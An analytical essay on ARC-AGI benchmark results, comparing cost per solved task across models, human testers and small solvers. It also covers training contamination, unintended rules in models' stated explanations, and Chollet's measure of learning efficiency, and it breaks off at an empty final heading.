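Dividing the cost per task by accuracy gives the cost per solved task, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. The unsolved tasks usually can't be solved at that price.

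### Twelve GPU-minutes per puzzle

The ARC-AGI-2 contest allows each entry four GPUs for up to twelve hours. This comes to 48 GPU-hours, or 12 GPU-minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues put the winning 2025 entry's cost at $0.20 per task, which implies about $1 per GPU-hour.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 evaluation tasks, which would be 42 cents each. The two figures agree if the $50 pays for a whole run, because a run covers 240 tasks across the semi-private and private sets, at 21 cents each.

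At $1 per GPU-hour, NVARC's test-time training costs between 5 and 24 cents per task, and its whole procedure between 14 and 38 cents.

### The bill for o3-preview

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3-preview on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. With six chains of reasoning per task, the run cost $2,680, or about $27 per task, at the rate ARC Prize now uses. With 1,024 chains, it cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation but took about ten times as long, at 13.8 minutes per task, presumably because many chains ran in parallel.

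OpenAI did not sell the preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of the runs from the prices of models OpenAI did sell. In March 2025 it repriced the runs at the rate for o1-pro, an earlier reasoning model, and said it would update them again once o3 had an official price. In December 2025 it switched to the rate for o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

| Rate | Per million tokens | Six chains, per task | 1,024 chains, per task |
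|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | About $600 | $200 | About $34,000 |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $600 per million tokens comes from a line in ARC Prize's table that ARC Prize seems not to have updated in its second revision. The line still lists $66,772 for the 111 million tokens that o3-preview generated on the 400 public tasks with six chains. At $80 per million, the cost would be about $8,900, or $22 per task instead of the listed $167. The $34,000 figure applies the same $600 rate to 57 million tokens. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues estimated $20,000, which is only 100 times their figure for the cheaper setting, although the larger run used 170 times as many tokens.

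ARC Prize accepted the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard because the run cost less than the $10,000 limit. At o1-pro's rate, the run would have cost about $20,000 and exceeded that limit.

At any of these rates, the last few points were expensive. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks out of 100 and cost $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task. The average cost per solved task rose from $35 to about $5,200.

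The philosopher Toby Ord criticized reports of o3's gains that left out the cost. He called the larger run "preposterous". By his count, the model produced about 137 pages in each of its 1,024 attempts, or some 43 million words per task, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He put the cost at about $30,000 per task, for puzzles his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. Ord accepted that the result was an achievement of some kind but did not think that intelligence solves puzzles this way.

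His dollar figure reflects the older rate, but his word count doesn't depend on prices. The objection applies much less to the smaller run, which used about 250,000 words per task and still scored 70 points above GPT-4o. The system also had to choose what to submit from its 1,024 attempts without knowing which were right, so they didn't count as 1,024 guesses at the answer. GPT-4o would probably have gained far less from the same number of attempts. Still, anyone who compared 87.5% with earlier scores and ignored the cost would have badly misjudged how practical the method was.

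ARC Prize agrees with Ord about reporting. It wrote in June 2025 that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science", because developers can raise accuracy by spending more. Since ARC-AGI-2, it has published a cost with every score. Chollet and colleagues argue that brute-force search could solve any ARC task given unlimited resources, so a score means little without a measure of efficiency. They chose cost because it is the easiest measure to compare between people and machines.

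### The price of extra points

The refinement harnesses of late 2025 were similarly expensive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. A harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54% at $31 per task, according to Chollet and colleagues. Each additional task solved with the harness cost about $131, compared with $2.61 for each task the model solved by itself. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

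Some of this spending was unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. A system that can't detect when its answer is correct keeps using tokens to check it.

Harnesses soon became much cheaper. Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported that its evolutionary search raised Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42 per task. The same method raised Kimi K2.5, an open model, from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67, and brought Gemini 3.1 Pro to 95% at $8.71. Kimi with the harness matched Gemini 3 Flash without it, so extra computation can make up for a weaker model, though using a better model may cost less.

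More reasoning can also reduce the total cost. In the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning off and 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures cover a whole run with ARC Prize's standard harness. Playing a game takes many requests to the model, so a model that plans well can save more on requests than it spends on reasoning. More reasoning can't save money this way on the static puzzles, because the model answers each one in a single request.

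### Prices at similar scores

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen very quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private sets without an added harness. The last column gives the cost per task divided by accuracy, excluding fixed costs.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, six chains | 75.7% | $27 | $35 |
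| Jun 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 | $0.82 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | $0.66 |
| Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 | $22 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |

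The June 2025 prices and the December figure for Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize. The forum posts *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* give the prices for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The last line for each collection is from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

On ARC-AGI-1, the price of a score of about 75% fell 54-fold in the eleven months from o3-preview to Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek's model then scored 14 points higher at about one twenty-fifth of Gemini's price, and it scored 84.0% even at its lowest effort setting. Overall, the price fell from $27 to two cents in nineteen months, or about 1,300-fold. The drop is 10,000-fold from the $200 that ARC Prize listed for most of 2025.

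At the top of the range, a score of 87.5% cost $4,560 per task in December 2024. By July 2026, a slightly higher score cost two cents per task.

ARC-AGI-2 has no good early starting point for comparing prices, because the models of June 2025 all scored below 10%. DeepSeek's model came less than eight months after GPT-5.2, at one forty-eighth of the price, and scored 8.5 points higher. According to ARC Prize, DeepSeek's next version scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the two collections in October 2026, so similar scores may have become even cheaper.

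A price of two cents could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents before rounding, and each score comes from a single run. The change is large enough that neither problem matters much.

### Lower prices and less computation

A model's price can fall even when it does the same amount of work. The second repricing of o3-preview cut its bill to about an eighth, though the tokens stayed the same.

Prices also vary among models available at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 33% on ARC-AGI-1, but Pro cost 15 times as much. OpenAI's o3-pro cost eight times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower. A buyer who switched to the cheaper model in either pair would have paid much less without any technical progress.

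Some of the saving with DeepSeek's model must come from cheaper tokens, fewer tokens or both. If the model wrote as many tokens per task as o3-preview, 335,000, they would cost two cents only at a rate of about six cents per million. If the rate was higher, it must have written fewer. ARC Prize publishes the models' outputs on public tasks, so anyone could count those tokens and estimate how much each cause contributed.

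Faster software also reduces the cost of each token. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the July model as a further fine-tuned version of an existing one, released with a small module that drafts upcoming tokens, as in Frieder's system. The main model can then produce an answer of the same length in less time on the hardware.

The offline contest gives a better measure of computation because its hardware limit stays fixed. Faisal reports winning scores of 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. If both winners used their full allowance, the computation per solved task fell from about 50 GPU-minutes to 13, or from $0.83 to about $0.22 at $1 per GPU-hour.

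That is a fall of less than fourfold, but it probably understates the progress. A 2026 system could presumably reach 24% with far less than its full allowance, and the 2025 winner could not solve the extra tasks at all. The comparison also leaves out all the work that the entrants and the developers of their models did before the contest run.

### What the practice puzzles cost

NVARC generated its puzzles before the contest, which turned running costs into fixed costs. NVIDIA's account of the work does not state what hardware was used, or for how many hours, to generate the puzzles or train on them. The size of the collection suggests that the cost was substantial but is not enough to calculate it.

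Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues trained their small model on 64 H100 processors, which supply 1,536 GPU-hours a day. That equals the GPU-hours of 32 full contest runs, and the H100s are much faster than the processors used in the contest.

The major commercial developers have not published what they spend on ARC-like puzzles, so the second and third costs are unknown for their models.

The formula can still show when synthetic training might pay for itself. In late 2025, the obvious alternative to NVARC's system was Gemini 3 Pro, at $2.61 per solved ARC-AGI-2 task. With the invented fixed cost of $10,000, NVARC's system would have become cheaper after serving about 23,000 tasks. By July 2026, DeepSeek's model cost 7 cents per solved task, while NVARC's running costs alone were $0.83, so NVARC's system would have been more expensive for any number of tasks, even if its synthetic training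 had cost nothing.

Entrants in the offline contest could not buy answers from either service, so synthetic training still made sense for NVARC.

### Paying people, and very small solvers

When o3-preview appeared, ARC Prize noted that it could pay a person about $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task, and had done so. Online crowd workers were cheaper. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that they received $10 for attempting five ARC-AGI-1 tasks and could earn a $1 bonus. At their 64.2% success rate on the evaluation tasks, that comes to about $3.30 per solved task.

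For ARC-AGI-2, the same post says the foundation paid its testers $5 per solved task plus $115 to $150 for showing up. Each tester attempted 33 test inputs on average and succeeded on about 62%, so each correct answer cost about $11 to $12 in total. The post says GPT-5.2 was already cheaper than people at $1.90 per task. Counting its failures raises that to $3.59 per solved task, which is still cheaper.

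ARC Prize points out in its account of ARC-AGI-3 that most of a tester's pay is for time and willingness to take part. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. The foundation also calculated the cost of the energy a tester's brain uses. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game.

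Human testers took an average of 2.7 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task. On the same assumptions, their brains used less than 0.02 cents' worth of electricity per task. By this measure, people are still more than a hundred times cheaper than DeepSeek's model. The comparison is unfair to the model, though, because its retail price also covers hardware, buildings and staff.

The cheapest solvers use no pretrained language model.

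| Solver | Test set | Cost per task | Score | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | $0.000035 | 13.33% | $0.0003 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | $0.0017 | 44% | $0.004 |
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20 GPU-minutes | 20% | 100 GPU-minutes |

AlexNot, the search program with no neural network, takes about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger calculate that this makes it more than 5,000 times cheaper than the best contest entries of 2025. Their figure excludes the labour of designing its pattern detectors, which replaces training in such a system and, like training, is a fixed cost.

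Vakde's network trains from random weights in an hour and a half on a rented RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Training it and answering the 400 public tasks costs 67 cents in total. CompressARC is also small and needs no earlier training, but it costs more because it starts again with every puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070. At the 45 cents per hour that Vakde's figures imply for his faster card, that would be 15 cents per puzzle, or 75 cents per solved puzzle.

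### Whether the puzzles should pay for pretraining

Vakde objects to charts that place his network beside language models. His 67 cents covers all of the network's training, while a language model's cost per task leaves out an enormous amount of earlier training. He argues that a low price at test time proves little, because a developer with unlimited training compute can make the test puzzles familiar to a model in advance. He would put the two kinds of system on separate charts.

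Vakde's accounting has also drawn criticism. His network trains on all the test puzzles together, so dividing the total cost by 400 makes each puzzle look very cheap. Someone with a single new puzzle would have to train the network again and would probably get a much lower score. Vakde accepted that the comparison with language models was uneven. He now reports the total cost and compares his network only with similar solvers.

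The main argument against counting pretraining as a cost of solving the puzzles is that the same model also writes code, translates and answers questions, and its developer would have trained it even if ARC had never existed. If pretraining cost a hypothetical $100 million, charging it all to 240 contest tasks would add about $417,000 to each, while spreading it over a trillion requests of all kinds would add a hundredth of a cent to each.

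A common accounting rule is to charge an activity only with the costs that would disappear without it. Under this rule, the cost of pretraining an open model doesn't count toward the contest entries that use it. The cost of NVARC's synthetic puzzles and fine-tuning does count toward ARC, since a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens is of little use for anything else. The cost of any ARC-like training that a commercial developer added for the sake of the benchmark also counts, but outsiders can't tell how much of this training there was.

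Adding a share of the pretraining cost to a retail price might also double-count some of that cost, because the price may already include part of it. The $5 paid to a human solver doesn't cover that person's upbringing or schooling, which served many other purposes too.

I think the accounting rule is right for estimating the cost of solving one more puzzle, but wrong for measuring how much experience a system needed before it could solve the puzzles. Sharing a model's training among many uses lowers the cost for each user but doesn't reduce the amount of training.

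## Whether correct answers rest on the intended rule

Outsiders can't see how many ARC-like puzzles commercial models were trained on, which makes it harder to judge what a correct answer shows and what it cost. A correct grid can mislead because the model may have seen the test task, practised on tasks so similar that it had little left to work out, or used a rule that would fail on other inputs.

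The intended rule in the column-fill task is to copy the coloured cell into every row below it. But the demonstrations also fit "fill down to the fourth row", because every grid in the puzzle is four cells high. A model using that rule would pass the test but stop too early on a taller grid. If the demonstrations were badly chosen and the coloured cell were always in the second column, a model could learn "fill the second column from the cell down", which would pass only if the test cell happened to be in that column too.

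### Leaked tasks and familiar tasks

Hidden test sets mainly protect against leaked answers. Chen's 91.25% on the private set can't plausibly come from memorised answers. Leaks are harder to rule out for commercial models' scores on the semi-private set, but Chen's result suggests that scores above 90% are possible without a leak.

Hidden sets protect much less against practice on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues call this problem "knowledge overfitting". An overfitted model usually does badly on new tasks, but a model with knowledge overfitting does well on the hidden tasks because they resemble the public ones and it has trained on a great deal of similar material. For example, it might have practised filling columns in every direction, with and without obstacles, but never seen the column-fill task itself.

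Their main evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's standard display uses for those digits. The model therefore almost certainly learned this colour code in training and recognised the format.

This shows that the model knew the benchmark, but not that it had seen hidden tasks or been trained on synthetic ones, since the colour code also appears in public software for drawing the puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help solve column-fill. ARC Prize isn't sure how much this kind of exposure raises scores.

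In a small experiment, GPT-5.2 scored lower when the familiar format of the tasks was changed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and ran the model twice on the public evaluation tasks. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks, but part of it may have other causes, since models rarely see grids of punctuation and may split them into tokens differently. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, so it did not depend entirely on the usual digits.

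As another check, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated and hand-reviewed 1,600 new tasks in the style of the ConceptARC collection, which has been public since 2023. Eight open reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the old tasks and 31.2% on the new ones. Leaked answers could explain some of the gap, but the new tasks also differ in design. Many of the new counting tasks, for example, require drawing the count as stripes over the input instead of as separate bars. The models also ranked in a similar order on both sets, so the drop is a poor measure of leakage.

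### The quarrel over o3

The best-known dispute about training concerned the preview version of o3, which OpenAI had trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argued that such training turns a test of working things out from scratch into a test of memorised rules. It also guessed that most of o3's score came from the ARC data, reasoning that OpenAI would otherwise have published a result for a version trained without it.

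Commenters replied that the public training set exists to be trained on, and that OpenAI hadn't used all of it. They argued that the hidden tasks follow different rules, so training on the public ones would mainly teach a model the answer format and how to approach such puzzles. They added that people also need practice to do most jobs well. One commenter pointed out that nobody had complained when an earlier leading system trained only on ARC tasks during the test.

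The author apologised for the accusation and put "cheated" in quotation marks, but still argued that readers needed a caveat when comparing o3 with general models that had not trained on ARC-like questions. The author suggested reporting separate scores for systems that had used human-written puzzles and answers and those that had not.

The training was not cheating, since the rules allowed it. The narrower objection is sound, but as another commenter said, most advances in machine learning change the training data along with the method, so they would need the same caveat. OpenAI's silence about a version without this training is weak evidence, because a company can have many reasons for not publishing a test.

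According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said that it had not trained the version of o3 that it released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI, though the model had probably been exposed to some of the public tasks indirectly. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, even though it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks at medium effort. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore didn't require direct training on the public tasks.

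### Asking models for their rules

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, even if the test set is clean or the model is untrained. Beger and colleagues therefore asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule along with each answer. They used the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, whose puzzles each focus on one simple idea, such as "inside and outside". Each model had one attempt at each input with the grids as text and one with the grids as images.

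The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. For comparison, the researchers used answers from an earlier study in which people worked from images. The models could run Python in the tests shown here.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
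|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids, from text | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | – |
| Correct grids, from images | 29.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 73% |
| **Rules given with correct grids** | from text | from text | from text | from images |
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Not classifiable | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

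About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about position, o3 proposed extending the colour with the largest number, which happened to be the right colour in each demonstration. A similar rule for column-fill would be "copy the largest number downward", which works because the background is 0 but would fail if a 3 were on a background of 5s.

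Other unintended rules are harder to fault. For a puzzle about containment, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. A programmer might define "outside" that way. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the human idea, not as wrong, so the 27% does not measure how many rules would fail on new inputs.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often unintended rules produce wrong grids. When o3 stated the intended rule, about 96% of its grids were correct, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Unintended rules are therefore a weakness, but about half of them already fail the ordinary test.

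This limits how much of the latest scores such shortcuts could explain. If they also failed 45% of the time on ARC-AGI-2, a model scoring 95.8% could be using them on at most about 9% of the tasks. The estimate is crude, because a second attempt can succeed where the first failed and because ConceptARC puzzles are simpler than those in ARC-AGI-2. Nobody has published a classification of the rules used by models that score this high.

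The human figure is also uncertain, because the earlier study kept people's rules only for correct answers, and almost a fifth of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended, the share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be smaller than the headline gap.

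People can also solve a puzzle but explain it badly, as they did in the 4.1% of correct human answers that came with an incorrect rule. Models may do the same. The stated rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of the text cases, so the explanations were not arbitrary, but a model could still have found the grid some other way. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, they classified a model's rule the same way in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

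People might also use number-based shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. When o3 was given images instead, about 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, perhaps because it could use Python to convert the images back into numbers.

When the puzzles were presented as images, grid scores instead understated how often models found the intended rule. O3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Models often identified the rule but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, which fits the earlier experiments on perception.

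### Five other uses of a rule

Someone who understands column-fill should be able to do more with the rule than solve one test input. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test this directly. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for correct answers that hide a lack of understanding. For each puzzle, the benchmark sets five tests beyond the usual one:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that applies the rule. The benchmark runs it on the original examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones.
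- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule. One might show a cell that fills upward. The model must get all five right.
- **Constrained generation:** invent a new input and its correct output.
- **Editing:** repair a faulty pair, such as one with a gap in the filled column, without changing too much of it.
- **Inversion:** start from an output and find an input that would produce it.

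The researchers ran five models twice on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, mostly at low reasoning effort. They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which they judge to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1 training tasks** | | | | | |
| Usual test | 84.2% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 63.4% | 72.9% |
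| Definition | 73.6% | 79.2% | 66.8% | 64.5% | 56.6% |
| Classification | 83.8% | 75.9% | 71.5% | 63.5% | 42.4% |
| Constrained generation | 77.2% | 88.0% | 78.9% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Editing | 84.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Inversion | 85.1% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| All five new tests | 46.6% | 58.2% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 20.6% |
| **P-ARC** | | | | | |
| Usual test | 31% | 45% | 64% | 17% | 24% |
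| All five new tests | 6% | 4% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the models scored 25 to 52 percentage points lower for passing all five tests than on the usual test. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids but matched Claude at passing all five tests, so the usual score is an unreliable guide to how flexibly a model can use a rule.

Much of the gap arises because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from real failures of understanding, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each test once, and in 20.2% when given one kind of test five times. When they left out constrained generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures would therefore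 have appeared if the researchers had repeated one test.

Results on the same 20 tasks suggest that GPT-5.4 often had the right rule but applied it unreliably. Its programs still passed when run on up to 10,000 further examples, but over ten new rounds of the other tests, it failed at least once on 15 of the tasks.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. From the published counts, after writing a correct program, the five models together misjudged 7% of the candidate pairs, got 16% of their invented pairs wrong and failed 10% of the inversions. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This figure is less informative than the error rates because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. Each test took place in a separate conversation,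 so the model had to infer the rule again and could not consult its program.

The models scored far lower on the new P-ARC tasks, even on the usual test. At least one of them had trained on the training tasks, an advantage that P-ARC removes. But P-ARC is also harder, and the study can't separate the two causes. The models had particular trouble rejecting wrong outputs that people had drawn, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on P-ARC.

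Nobody has measured how people do on the five tests. The P-ARC team checked only that at least one member other than a task's author could produce the correct grid. Many people who can solve column-fill couldn't write a Python program for it. More reasoning would probably raise the models' scores. Claude passed all five tests on 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a thinking budget, but on only 21.8% without one.

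A more basic difficulty is deciding which new inputs a rule should cover. The benchmark's own examples closely resemble the demonstrations. When the researchers used re-ARC's much more varied examples instead, the share of programs that passed fell to about 3%. They do not blame the models, because some of re-ARC's generators extend a rule in ways that no solver could infer. "Fill down to the fourth row" is a milder case. It is right for every grid like those in the column-fill puzzle, and it is wrong only if we assume the designer meant a different rule.

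### More test inputs for each puzzle

A simpler way to detect a rule that gives a correct answer by luck is to test it on more inputs. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new tasks three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test input on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%.

On about 70% of the tasks, the model succeeded on some inputs and failed on others. It may have found rules that covered only some cases, or found the right rule but made mistakes writing out the grids. Even a model with the right rule and a 95% success rate on each input would get all ten inputs right only 60% of the time. Ambiguous puzzles are a less likely explanation, because the team checked every task and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or unclear demonstrations.

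The number of demonstrations made a large difference for VARC, a small network that treats the grids as images. When trained on the three demonstrations of each task, it got all ten inputs right on 2% of the tasks. With 24 demonstrations, it did so on 58.3%. Three demonstrations evidently fit too many possible rules for this network to identify the intended one. A reasoning model can compare possible rules before it answers, so it may need fewer demonstrations.

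The same study also found evidence that models do not rely only on surface patterns. The researchers recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations. They then compared the activity for one task with that for a second task needing the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and a third needing a different one. In the middle layers, the activity was more similar for the two tasks that shared an operation 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 71.6% when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, while measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave about 60%.

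The model therefore seems to represent what a puzzle does to its objects as well as how the grids look. Mondorf and colleagues have not yet altered these representations to see whether the answers change, so the model may form them without using them to solve the puzzles.

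## Whether the scores show efficient learning

A model that finds the intended rule and applies it to ten new inputs may still have needed far more practice than a person would, and we can't tell this from its answers alone. To judge how efficiently it learned, we need a measure that accounts for what went into the system, such as the one Chollet proposed in 2019.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet describes intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. To make this exact, he borrows a way of measuring information from computer science. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*, and *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when it can read *r* for free. The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

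*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ],

where the sum covers every course of training *C* after which the system can solve the task.

| Term | Meaning | In the column-fill task |
|---|---|---|
| *ω*, value | How much the person using the measure cares about the task | The same as for other ARC tasks |
| *θ*, skill | The level of performance that counts as solving the task | Exact outputs on new grids |
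| *p*(*C*) | The probability of that course of training | The chance of getting demonstrations that the system can learn from |
| *GD*, difficulty of generalisation | The share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest fit to the demonstrations supplies | The change from "fill down to the fourth row" to "fill down to the edge" |
| *P*, built-in knowledge | The share of the solution that the system has at the start | The ideas "below" and "edge", or a ready-made filling operation |
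| *E*, experience | The new and relevant information in the training examples | What the three pairs reveal |

The last three terms compare the lengths of programs. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that solves the task, *Fit* the shortest that fits the training examples, and *start* the system before it meets the task. Then

*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Fit*, *start*) / *H*(*Sol*),

*P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *start*)] / *H*(*Sol*),

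*E* = Σₜ [*H*(*Sol* | *stateₜ*) − *H*(*Sol* | *stateₜ*, *dataₜ*)] / *H*(*Sol*),

where *t* counts the steps of training.

Suppose two systems, Novice and Veteran, see the same three demonstration pairs for a typical task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Novice starts with little more than the ideas of an object and an edge. Veteran has practised thousands of puzzles in which cells fall, spread and fill columns.

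| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution known at the start | 20 | 80 |
| Bits learned from the demonstrations | 30 | 10 |
| Bits the system has to bridge by itself | 50 | 10 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Tasks solved | 90% | 90% |
| Efficiency by the formula | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An ARC score measures only the share of tasks solved, so the two systems would get the same score. By Chollet's measure, Novice is nine times as efficient as Veteran. Veteran's practice lowers its efficiency by raising *P* and by reducing how much it has to generalise.

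Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no program can find *H* for every string. The formula is still useful for checking arguments because it specifies what counts. Only information relevant to the task counts as knowledge, so the formula barely penalizes a system for also knowing a great deal about history. Repeated examples stop counting once the system has absorbed them, and the formula doesn't include computation.

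### The critique

The case against the scores is short:

1. A system learns efficiently if it gains a lot of skill from little built-in knowledge and experience.
2. The systems with high ARC scores have used vast amounts of both.
3. Their scores therefore do not show that they learn efficiently.

The conclusion would follow even if outsiders didn't know how much knowledge and experience the systems had used. But a critic needs the second premise as written to argue that the systems learn *inefficiently*.

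The ARC Prize Foundation gives some support for that premise in *ARC-AGI-3*. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check its solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until the model has practised on millions of tasks. The foundation argues that such dense practice can greatly reduce, or even remove, the need to adapt to a new puzzle, which would put the model in Veteran's position. Chollet also wrote in his 2019 paper that developers should not use a test like ARC on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Taken strictly, this would rule out nearly every high-scoring system.

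Vakde trains a small transformer from random weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, he calls sample efficiency, or learning from few examples, the most important problem in AI. He thinks ARC tests it well only if entrants use no web text, synthetic puzzles or even transformed copies of the puzzles, and he regrets using such copies himself. He wants the foundation to ban entrants from using synthetic data on both static collections.

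His evidence is that reasoning models did well on ARC-AGI-1 but scored lower on ARC-AGI-2. A model with general reasoning ability, he argues, should have done well on both. He adds that models without long reasoning have stayed in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that later training, probably on synthetic puzzles, produced the gains.

Neither observation is conclusive. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are larger and more intricate, so a general reasoner of modest ability would also have done worse on them. A model's score without long reasoning doesn't reliably show what it was trained on either. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gains a lot from reasoning, but it may have learned to reason by training on similar puzzles.

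Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud raise a different objection in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written after o3's result. They argue that ARC problems are of a very particular type, which a system can solve by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. The system can test each combination on the demonstrations before submitting an answer. Most problems outside the benchmark come with no list of operations and no safe way to test an answer in advance, so they think this kind of success is weak evidence of general intelligence.

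The history of the benchmark partly supports Pfister and Jud. Brute-force search produced most of the early successes on ARC-AGI-1. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the search program by Case and Danger did about as well as the third-placed 2025 contest entry did on private ones. But the program solved only a small share of the public tasks, whereas language models now solve more than 90% of them. Pfister and Jud also say that o3 worked by trying large numbers of possibilities, though outsiders could only guess this from how much computation it used.

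### Replies to the premises

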